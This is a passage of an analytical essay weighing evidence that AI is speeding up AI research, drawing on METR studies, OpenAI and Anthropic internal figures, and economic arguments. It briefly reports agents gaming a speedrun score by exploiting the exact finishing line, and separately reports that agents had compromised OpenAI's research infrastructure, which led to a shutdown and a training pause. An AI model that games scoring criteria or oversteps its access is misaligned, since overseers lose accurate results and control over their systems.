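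METR has since turned to a smaller number of harder problems. In September, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, to judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. Two months later, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still described these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

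### From time horizons to useful work

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and a computer can score the result, while a researcher often has to work with other people towards a goal that nobody has defined precisely. Results on tidy tasks can therefore make AI look more useful than it is. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The problem remained in November, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

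Forecasters also have to convert a time horizon into a speed-up, with hardly any evidence on how to do it. METR researchers tried to do this in a planning exercise, spending two hours acting as if they had a model with a 200-hour time horizon. They found that agents would carry out ideas as soon as someone thought of them, so the researchers would spend their time understanding results or checking the agents' work.

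The exercise suggested that people would be about three times as productive with the imagined model as with the models of February 2026. If a 17-fold increase in the time horizon makes people three times as fast, their speed is proportional to the horizon raised to the power of 0.39, so each doubling of the horizon makes them about 1.3 times as fast. If the horizon doubled every four months, people would get a little more than twice as fast each year.

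Only three people took part in the main exercise, and they were guessing about a model that didn't exist. But there is good reason to expect an exponent well below 1, because even as agents take on longer tasks, people still have to decide what the agents should do and whether the results are right.

### How much human work an agent can replace

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon for research problems that are never finished because someone could always improve the score. It is the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the person does on larger ones. METR's expenditure horizons for the NanoGPT speedrun range from zero to about $3,000.

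The result depends heavily on METR's estimate that a 1 per cent improvement takes about $2,500 worth of human work. The two contestants it interviewed remembered spending an average of 24 hours on each of six improvements, which together cut the training time by 9.8 per cent, or about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every contribution, adjusted those estimates to fit the contestants' memories, and settled on about 16 hours for each 1 per cent, at $150 an hour. It then recalculated the horizons with other costs.

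| Cost of a 1 per cent improvement by people | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true cost is probably above $2,500, since METR's figure leaves out the research papers that inspired some of the improvements and much of the time people spent thinking about and discussing ideas. A higher cost would make the agents more valuable. But even $14,400 is small compared with the $250,000 of human work that METR estimates went into the speedrun over two years.

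The agents also tended to find improvements that were less useful. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of their ideas, but those ideas accounted for only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the others took advantage of the exact finishing line, for example by stopping as soon as the model reached the target. GPT-5.5 tried around 650 variants, most of them small changes to the same few settings. The maintainer described such changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would do little for other models. However, one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way of loading the training data, impressed him.

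Later models do much better on a similar problem. For *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the best program that contestants had submitted needed 2,600. GPT-5.5 closed 8 per cent of that gap, Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent, and Fable 5 closed 82 per cent, reaching 2,726 steps.

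This is a large improvement on the agents METR tested, but the two results are not directly comparable. Prime Intellect's figures are each model's best result from several runs, and they don't show how much the same progress would have cost with people. The agents also started well behind the record, so a model whose training data included some of the later improvements would have had an easier task than the people who discovered them. METR lists such prior knowledge as a reason a test can overstate what an agent would add to research at the frontier.

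Neither test includes people working with agents, the combination that matters most for research uplift today. The 2025 trial shows that this combination can do worse than people alone.

### What technical workers report

A survey can cover a person's whole job, including work that nobody could turn into a test. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics, other researchers and company founders. It asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more their work was worth to them, their team or their managers because of AI (value). The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on which of three value questions was asked.

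People can truthfully report a large gain in speed and a much smaller gain in value. Suppose AI lets someone finish 40 hours of important work in 30, and they spend the other ten hours of the week making charts and small tools that would have taken 80 hours by hand. All of that work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so their speed has tripled. But if the charts and tools are worth as much as 20 hours of the important work, the value of the week's work has risen by only 50%.

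Value is closer to what a company gains, but people find it harder to judge. METR asked how long it would take to produce equally valuable work without AI, and also what fraction of the value would remain without it. These are almost the same quantity, so someone who answered "twice as long" to the first question should have answered "half" to the second, but the typical answers didn't match.

METR gives several reasons to suspect that the answers are too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied, and they may not be typical. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

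Participants also thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, and their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. METR's first trial, which was under way in March 2025, found that AI slowed developers down. The survey covered different people and kinds of work, so its 1.3 figure could be right, but the developers in the trial overestimated how much AI helped them.

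Anthropic's engineers reported a larger speed-up. The fourfold figure that Cunningham and colleagues used comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report Anthropic published with the model in April 2026. METR notes that the card's survey polled 130 people on Slack, a workplace messaging service. METR suspects that people who answer such polls think about how long their current tasks would take by hand, including tasks they took on only because AI made them easy.

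In METR's survey, a threefold increase in speed went with a 1.4-fold to 2-fold increase in value. If the same relationship held at Anthropic, and we scale the figures logarithmically, a fourfold speed-up would multiply value by about 1.5 to 2.4. This correction is rough and doesn't allow for people overstating both speed and value. In a separate set of answers in the same system card, only 4 of 18 people thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months' work on the software around it.

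METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers, who may be less biased than the people who do the work. Surveys repeated with the same wording could show whether the gain is growing even if every answer is too high, as long as people exaggerate by about the same amount each time.

### From faster coding to faster research

Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up individual researchers' coding would overstate how much it speeds up their research, because they also do other work. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast. The same work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56 per cent, of the original time, so total speed rises by a factor of about 1.8. If AI wrote all the code instantly, total speed would only double.

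Kwa starts with the same eightfold increase in code and the same half of work time spent coding, but calculates that the researcher's output rises by a factor of 2.8. The first calculation assumes that people do the same mix of work as before, only faster, so a researcher could never produce more than twice as much code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code into the company's shared codebase, so they must have changed their mix of work. Kwa assumes that they write the extra code because it is worth the time, although each additional piece adds less than the one before.

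The table compares the two assumptions for different amounts of coding. The research uplift figures again use Greenblatt's 55 per cent weight for labour.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Researcher's gain, same mix of work | Research uplift, same mix of work | Researcher's gain, Kwa's formula | Research uplift, Kwa's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
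| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 70 per cent | 2.6 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

Kwa's result for the researcher hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, because the amount of merged code already reflects how people divide their time. If code is of little use without more planning and analysis, people will spend less of their time coding. If coding falls from half of their time to 17 per cent, for example, they can produce eight times as much code only if each hour of coding yields 23 times as much as before. The small value of the extra code and the large amount of time saved roughly cancel out. Kwa considers a speed-up of more than 23 times implausible, which limits how much other work can be slowing the coders down.

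These estimates depend on whether the new code is worth as much as the old. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle estimate of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4 and the researcher's gain to 2.1. Kwa doubts that the correction should be much larger. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, so longer code can't easily explain the later increase.

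Nate Rush, who also worked on the 2025 trial, thinks Kwa concludes too much from a single measure. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as human code and that about half of it might have very little value. The eightfold increase in code would then shrink to about 2.7-fold. With Kwa's formula, the researcher's gain would be 1.6 and the research uplift 1.3. Kwa accepts that people write code they don't need, but argues that his formula already accounts for much of it because each additional piece of code counts for less.

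The formula also assumes that people divide their time in the way that produces the most research. They may instead write more code because it has become more fun or because the company watches the count. The count is an average for everyone who contributed code in the previous year, so it could change when the contributors do. A few people running many agents could also raise the average a lot while most of their colleagues gained little.

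In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic judged that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering, not research judgement. This is compatible with Kwa's higher figure of 2.5 to 2.8, which is for a researcher's output and not the whole company's progress. With Greenblatt's weights, researchers would need to produce about 3.5 times as much to double research effort.

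A research uplift of between 1.3 and 1.8 in the second quarter of 2026 fits most of this evidence. That is well below the eightfold rise in code and the fourfold speed-up that engineers reported, but it would still be a substantial change for Anthropic, whose models had no clear effect on engineering speed in early 2025. The range is for models Anthropic has since replaced, and the November pilot suggests newer ones help considerably more.

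Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing what share of their time its researchers now spend coding. It could also have an AI model remove unnecessary lines from samples of old and new code to see how much of the increase is padding. Outsiders have seen some of the company's internal evidence, but in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

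## Company records of AI use and the pace of progress

Trials and surveys cover only the people who agree to take part, but AI companies can count every session their staff run with an agent, every experiment and every code change. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published some of these counts. They help test the argument's claims that developers adopt their own models quickly and that AI progress has accelerated as a result.

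### How quickly OpenAI's researchers took up agents

At the start of 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and one in ten used more than $7,000, according to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026). A follow-up with the same main title (OpenAI, November 2026) put the median at $2,400. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users use up to $23,000 a day.

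OpenAI also added up how long its agents run. Before June, the agents in its research organisation together ran for fewer hours than the people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Relative to human work, their running time therefore at least tripled in about two and a half months. The agents' share of the hours, about three quarters, may not match their share of the research, because a running agent may be waiting for a test to finish, repeating a failed attempt, or building something that nobody would have paid a person to build.

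The share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding models rose even more steeply, by a factor of 100, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. Without the exact starting point, the increase shows how quickly habits changed but not how much research compute now goes to AI labour. A rise from 0.1 to 10 per cent would take a noticeable amount of compute away from experiments, while a rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would take very little.

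Researchers at OpenAI began asking their colleagues for less help, which is better evidence that agents replaced some human work. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions to spend the time improving its systems. Researchers also posted less often in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that received those questions instead. Researchers have no obvious reason to stop asking experts for help unless the agents' answers are good enough.

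In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute also grew a lot over that period, which would have allowed more experiments even without help from agents. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than its counts of code and experiments, because the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time.

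### What the agents can finish alone

Heavy use would mean little if the agents usually failed. OpenAI sorts the tasks researchers give to agents by how long each would probably take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share that agents completed without human help.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
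| 2–4 hours | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 4–8 hours | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could finish in about a quarter of attempts had more than doubled in seven months. This is consistent with METR's time horizons, and the evidence comes from work that researchers wanted done.

Agents also succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks when monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent when writing the code that serves finished models to users. The overall success rate therefore depends on which tasks people delegate. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from a quarter of the total to half, the overall rate would rise from 39 to 52 per cent without any improvement in the agents.

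OpenAI's researchers changed what they delegated. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, they did more of every kind of work, especially technical help and monitoring runs, where they are most reliable. Researchers also gave them longer and more ambitious tasks, which lowers the average. The table's bands correct for the length of a task but not its kind, so the doubling from 23 to 46 per cent reflects both better agents and different requests. I would be surprised if different requests explained all of it, since the rate rose steeply in both bands, but we can't separate the two effects using the public figures.

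The success rates also depend on who judges the tasks. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and those with a clear outcome may well be easier. The agents also still needed help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

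OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of that output. A decision takes far fewer words than a program, so planning would be a small share of a word count even if the agents did a lot of it. But OpenAI reports that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

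### Anthropic's records

Anthropic's figures show a similar pattern. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to Anthropic's shared codebase. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the same account that reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer.

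On the most open-ended requests, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation, and in about two hours it found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the work would normally have taken two to three days. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session succeeded, and Anthropic's engineers, like OpenAI's researchers, may have changed what they asked for.

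Tests with a fixed goal avoid that problem. With each new model, Anthropic repeats an exercise in which Claude tries to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the result doesn't suggest that real training would speed up 52-fold. The comparison between models is still fair because the task stayed the same.

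Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project, which was to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, while a team of agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

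Current models can often improve on a researcher's mistake but seldom beat a good decision, so the evidence on their research judgement is weaker than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic had picked the 129 moments in that comparison because the researcher's next move was unhelpful. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

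Adoption has also created new bottlenecks. Anthropic's employees now come up with far more tools, simulations and initiatives than the company can pursue, and people there can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Anthropic has started to automate code review, and estimates that an AI review of every past change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website.

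### Why adoption can be so fast inside developers

Two of Chan and colleagues' reasons for expecting early automation of AI research also help explain fast adoption. The first is that companies use new models internally before releasing them, and some models never reach the public. Anthropic's chart of success rates, for example, has separate entries for Mythos Preview when only staff could use it and after its release. The second is that much of the work has clear measures of success, so a researcher can hand over a task without reading every line of the result.

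Developers also have plenty of compute. At list prices, $2,400 a day comes to about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, which few employers would pay for a typical employee. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, though it gives up other uses of the chips.

Employees of AI developers can also repair the tools they use. When an agent fails because it doesn't understand an internal system, the people who notice can often change the agent, the system or the next model's training. Users at most other companies have to wait for the supplier. Ordinary firms have few of these advantages, so quick adoption inside AI developers is weak evidence of quick adoption elsewhere.

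Developers can also decide to hold adoption back. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August, early evidence that Astra, its most capable model, might have dangerous hacking abilities led to further restrictions. Over the next week, compute assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. The restrictions delayed work on Astra, but total computation barely changed because work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed compute.

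There is therefore good evidence for the premise of fast adoption at two leading companies. Both companies chose which figures to publish, but selection alone seems unlikely to explain them. The argument also requires the additional activity to produce better models sooner.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR investigated this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and looked at internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it supplied free AI use for the data analysis.

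METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that most but not all of the team held this view.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025, including models Anthropic had not released.

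| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in nearly two. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts only for error in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing METR's assumptions, especially about how difficulty is distributed across the tests. If the gap between a hard test and a very hard one counts for more, recent models appear to have improved faster. Brinsa reports that most alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer one over another.

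METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's scores may understate its earlier progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. METR also cautions that Anthropic improved relatively slowly before late 2025, which fits the first explanation. A company that has fallen behind can speed up temporarily by catching up.

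### A jump or a faster trend

A single unusually good model can look like a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the data also fit a jump with Claude Mythos Preview followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. On the original chart, the new trend is 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier one. That puts the earlier trend at about 15 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI found for the best models from any company, although the two scales may not match exactly.

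The table uses these numbers to show three histories that would all produce a gain of 29 points in the first year.

| | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Faster trend, no jump | 29 points | 29 points |
| Jump of 4 points and a somewhat faster trend | 29 points | 25 points |
| Jump of 14 points, then the old trend | 29 points | 15 points |

METR's data on unreleased models count against the last row. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could still argue for a single jump. The newer internal models stayed on the faster trend, and adding them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier.

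There are few of these models, and some may not be independent. dprkay notes that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and suspects that they are different versions of the same underlying model. If so, their scores add little information about the trend. I think there is good evidence that Anthropic's progress on this index has sped up, but it doesn't distinguish well between a 1.4-fold and a 2-fold speedup.

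### How METR separates AI from compute

Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. The simplest alternative explanation is that Anthropic began to increase its training compute faster. METR looked at the company's compute data and is confident that this did not cause the acceleration. Training compute kept growing, but growth at the old rate would only have kept progress at the old pace.

That leaves faster improvement in algorithms and data. AI assistance could explain it, but so could hiring, more compute for experiments, or a new training method that temporarily made progress easier. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace has exactly doubled, from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8 and everything else 0.2.

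This second step is mostly judgement. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for settling on a figure near 80 per cent.

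METR's check also covers only one kind of compute and leaves out the chips used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more of these chips. If AI lets people test three times as many ideas, a sensible company will want to run three times as many tests. With Greenblatt's weights, tripling labour alone multiplies research effort by 3^0.55, or about 1.8. Tripling experimental compute as well multiplies it by 3. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 per cent of that threefold increase and compute for 45 per cent. Dividing METR's 80 per cent in the same proportions gives 44 per cent for AI and 36 per cent for compute.

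Ordinary growth in compute already contributed to the earlier pace of progress. Kwa calculates that tripling compute every year, with the same weights, multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year. Tadepalli's explanation therefore requires experimental compute to have grown faster since October 2025 than before, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it has.

Tadepalli also assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same. In practice, a company has to buy it in a tight market or take it from training and paying customers. If the cost rises steeply, Anthropic would have added less compute, and more of the credit would go to AI. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80 per cent only if the cost of extra compute rises about 2.5-fold each time the amount doubles.

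The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips because AI had made those researchers more productive, METR could reasonably credit AI with the result. But the software-only path assumes that the stock of chips is fixed. By Tadepalli's figures, the same AI systems would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.4, instead of 1.8, if experimental compute had kept growing at its old rate. Anthropic could settle much of the disagreement by publishing how fast its experimental compute grew before and after October 2025.

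### How much AI must have helped

If AI did cause most of a doubling, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress, and training compute still contributes the same amount. For total progress to double, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as before, supplying one and a half times the old total. If algorithms used to supply two thirds of the progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

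Progress in algorithms depends on labour and experimental compute. If the two count equally and only labour has increased, speeding up that progress by a factor of 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10 to account for the easy discoveries that faster research has already used up. That is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, but staff answered with emoji, and METR gave the polls little weight.

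A tenfold gain is far above the estimates for a few months earlier. The most plausible range for research uplift at Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026 was 1.3 to 1.8, and Cotra's argument requires at least 2 to 3. Better models explain part of the difference. On the one task in METR's pilot study, people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. If Kwa's estimates for a researcher's output, 2 to 2.8, had risen by the same factor, research uplift would now be about 2.0 to 2.4. That is probably too high, because the pilot task suited AI well and Anthropic's staff already had models better than Opus 4.6 in the second quarter.

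The two sets of evidence are compatible only near the bottom of Cotra's range. If research uplift is lower than that, either the pace has less than doubled or AI caused less of the increase than METR thinks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the faster progress to reinforcement learning, which made models easier to improve for a given amount of research effort. If so, part of the acceleration might have happened without help from AI.

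### What the acceleration shows about bottlenecks

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In the dispute over whether labour can replace experimental compute, Davidson thinks the acceleration rules out the most extreme view, that extra labour achieves nothing without extra compute.

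If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5 and the two start with equal weights, adding labour alone can never more than double research effort. If AI labour has already more than doubled research effort at Anthropic, the elasticity must be above 0.5. It could still be 0.9, in which case compute would become a serious constraint only after a much larger increase in labour.

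This inference assumes that experimental compute has grown at its usual rate. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic increased it along with AI labour, the company never tested what happens when labour grows alone. METR's finding about bottlenecks might then be true only because Anthropic can keep adding chips. Some staff comments suggest this. One researcher said that only ideas and compute still held the work back, not code.

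The evidence also can't show whether algorithms would keep improving if training runs stopped getting larger, because Anthropic's kept growing. METR found that AI alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell which ones METR examined most closely or how near any of them might be.

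### OpenAI's own index

A similar acceleration at a second company would make it less likely that Anthropic's acceleration had a temporary cause specific to Anthropic. OpenAI's November report tracks an index the company built itself, the OpenAI ECI, alongside lines of code and numbers of experiments. But the two companies use separate indices, so a difference between their trends could come from the choice of tests. A company also knows which benchmarks go into its index and may have trained its models on similar tasks.

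METR's analysis of models from all developers comes closer to a common measure. Its estimate of 1.4 is the best reason to think progress has sped up by less than Anthropic's index suggests. OpenAI's September report is cautious about cause and effect too. The company says its findings are consistent with many employees' impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it doesn't estimate by how much.

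An outside group could reduce the effect of tuning to familiar benchmarks by giving all the companies' models, including unreleased ones, the same new set of tests. New tests would also help because AECI is running out of questions that Anthropic's best models get wrong.

Even a better index would mostly measure performance on well-specified tasks. METR limits its main conclusion to such tasks and is uncertain how they relate to broader abilities, so a doubling on AECI is better evidence of narrow acceleration than of broad acceleration.

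### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions but redacted most of METR's best evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, other measures of the steps between AI use and better models, and forecasts. Anthropic says the details could help competitors speed up. METR lists in a table what it could and couldn't discuss, and reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

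METR's case may be stronger than the public evidence suggests, because it saw confidential evidence as well as the benchmark scores before reaching its estimate of about 2. But readers have to trust its judgement, and the arrangement put some pressure on that judgement. METR depends on companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR worked only from records and interviews. It never asked to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic didn't offer.

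Anthropic planned to check how it divides its compute between improving capabilities and making models safe, but cancelled the check halfway through. The check might not have shown how much compute went to experiments, but without it, outsiders have even less information about how the company uses its chips.

Earlier reviews show why such access is valuable. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. It also criticised the company for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

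The next risk report, in August, did address that possibility, but its public and private versions differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. It judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold. The public version was accurate, but its readers could not have known from it how close Anthropic's estimate was to two.

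## Whether economic effects come later

In late 2026, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. In a survey published earlier that year, nine in ten executives said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment. So far, faster AI research has come before widespread economic effects, as the argument implies.

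There are practical reasons to expect faster AI research to come before wider economic effects. An AI company's researchers can use a new model as soon as it is finished, without needing customers, licences or new equipment. A hospital that buys the same model has to satisfy regulators, train its staff and connect the model to patient records, and a mistake could kill someone.

These reasons explain why an AI company would adopt a capable model sooner than a hospital, but they don't show that AI research is easier to automate than other work. If research requires a more capable model than most jobs do, AI could spread through offices and shops before it contributes much to research.

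### Erdil and Barnett's objection

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue for that opposite order in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had described scientific research as central to how AI would benefit society. Erdil and Barnett think this view overstates how much research contributes to growth and understates how hard research is to automate.

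US labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and development and about the same to public research, so research accounts for about a fifth of the growth. Around half came from giving workers more capital, such as machinery and buildings. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing know-how.

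Erdil and Barnett then ask which kind of automation would raise output most. In the US, one per cent more labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent, and they estimate that one per cent more research raises it by about a fifth of that. Even if research drove all growth in total factor productivity, as Bloom and colleagues assumed, one per cent more research would raise output by about 0.3 per cent, half as much as labour does. The US also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, and most of the benefit of research goes to firms other than the one that paid for it. They conclude that AI companies will earn more by automating ordinary work than by automating research.

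The last part of the objection is that research takes more than abstract reasoning. O*NET, a survey of American occupations, lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others require handling samples, operating equipment, coordinating with colleagues or keeping track of a long project. AI that could do all of this could also do most ordinary jobs, and Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over many of those jobs first because they demand less.

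They also doubt that AI could greatly speed up its own development without more chips. One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. If the elasticity between labour and compute in AI research were also 0.7, and the two started with equal weights, adding researchers alone could never raise research effort to more than about five times its starting level.

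If Erdil and Barnett are right, AI will displace large numbers of workers before it produces explosive growth or rapid scientific progress. Faster AI research would then give little extra warning, because people would already have noticed the lost jobs.

### What comes first and what is worth most

Erdil and Barnett's growth figures help show where most of AI's economic value will come from, but a forecaster looking for a warning needs to know what happens first. The leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers, so automating all their work would hardly change national output by itself. It could still happen years before office work is automated, and could make that later automation possible.

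Erdil and Barnett expect companies to aim AI first at the work that pays best. But AI developers have an unusual incentive to automate their own research, because they keep much of the benefit as a lead over their rivals. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) describes AI research as the one job that every serious developer is trying to automate, with other work mattering to them mainly as a way to raise money. The essay predicts steady automation for AI researchers and a more abrupt change for teachers and fiction writers, whose work the companies will turn to later.

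Other critics reply that medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers, who don't handle toxic samples. AI researchers are also very well paid, so replacing them could be worthwhile even if the first capable systems cost a lot to run. Mistakes also matter less in AI research than in surgery, because a hundred failed ideas do little harm if the next one succeeds. Some add that governments may push AI into chip design and weapons research first, even if broad automation would produce more growth.

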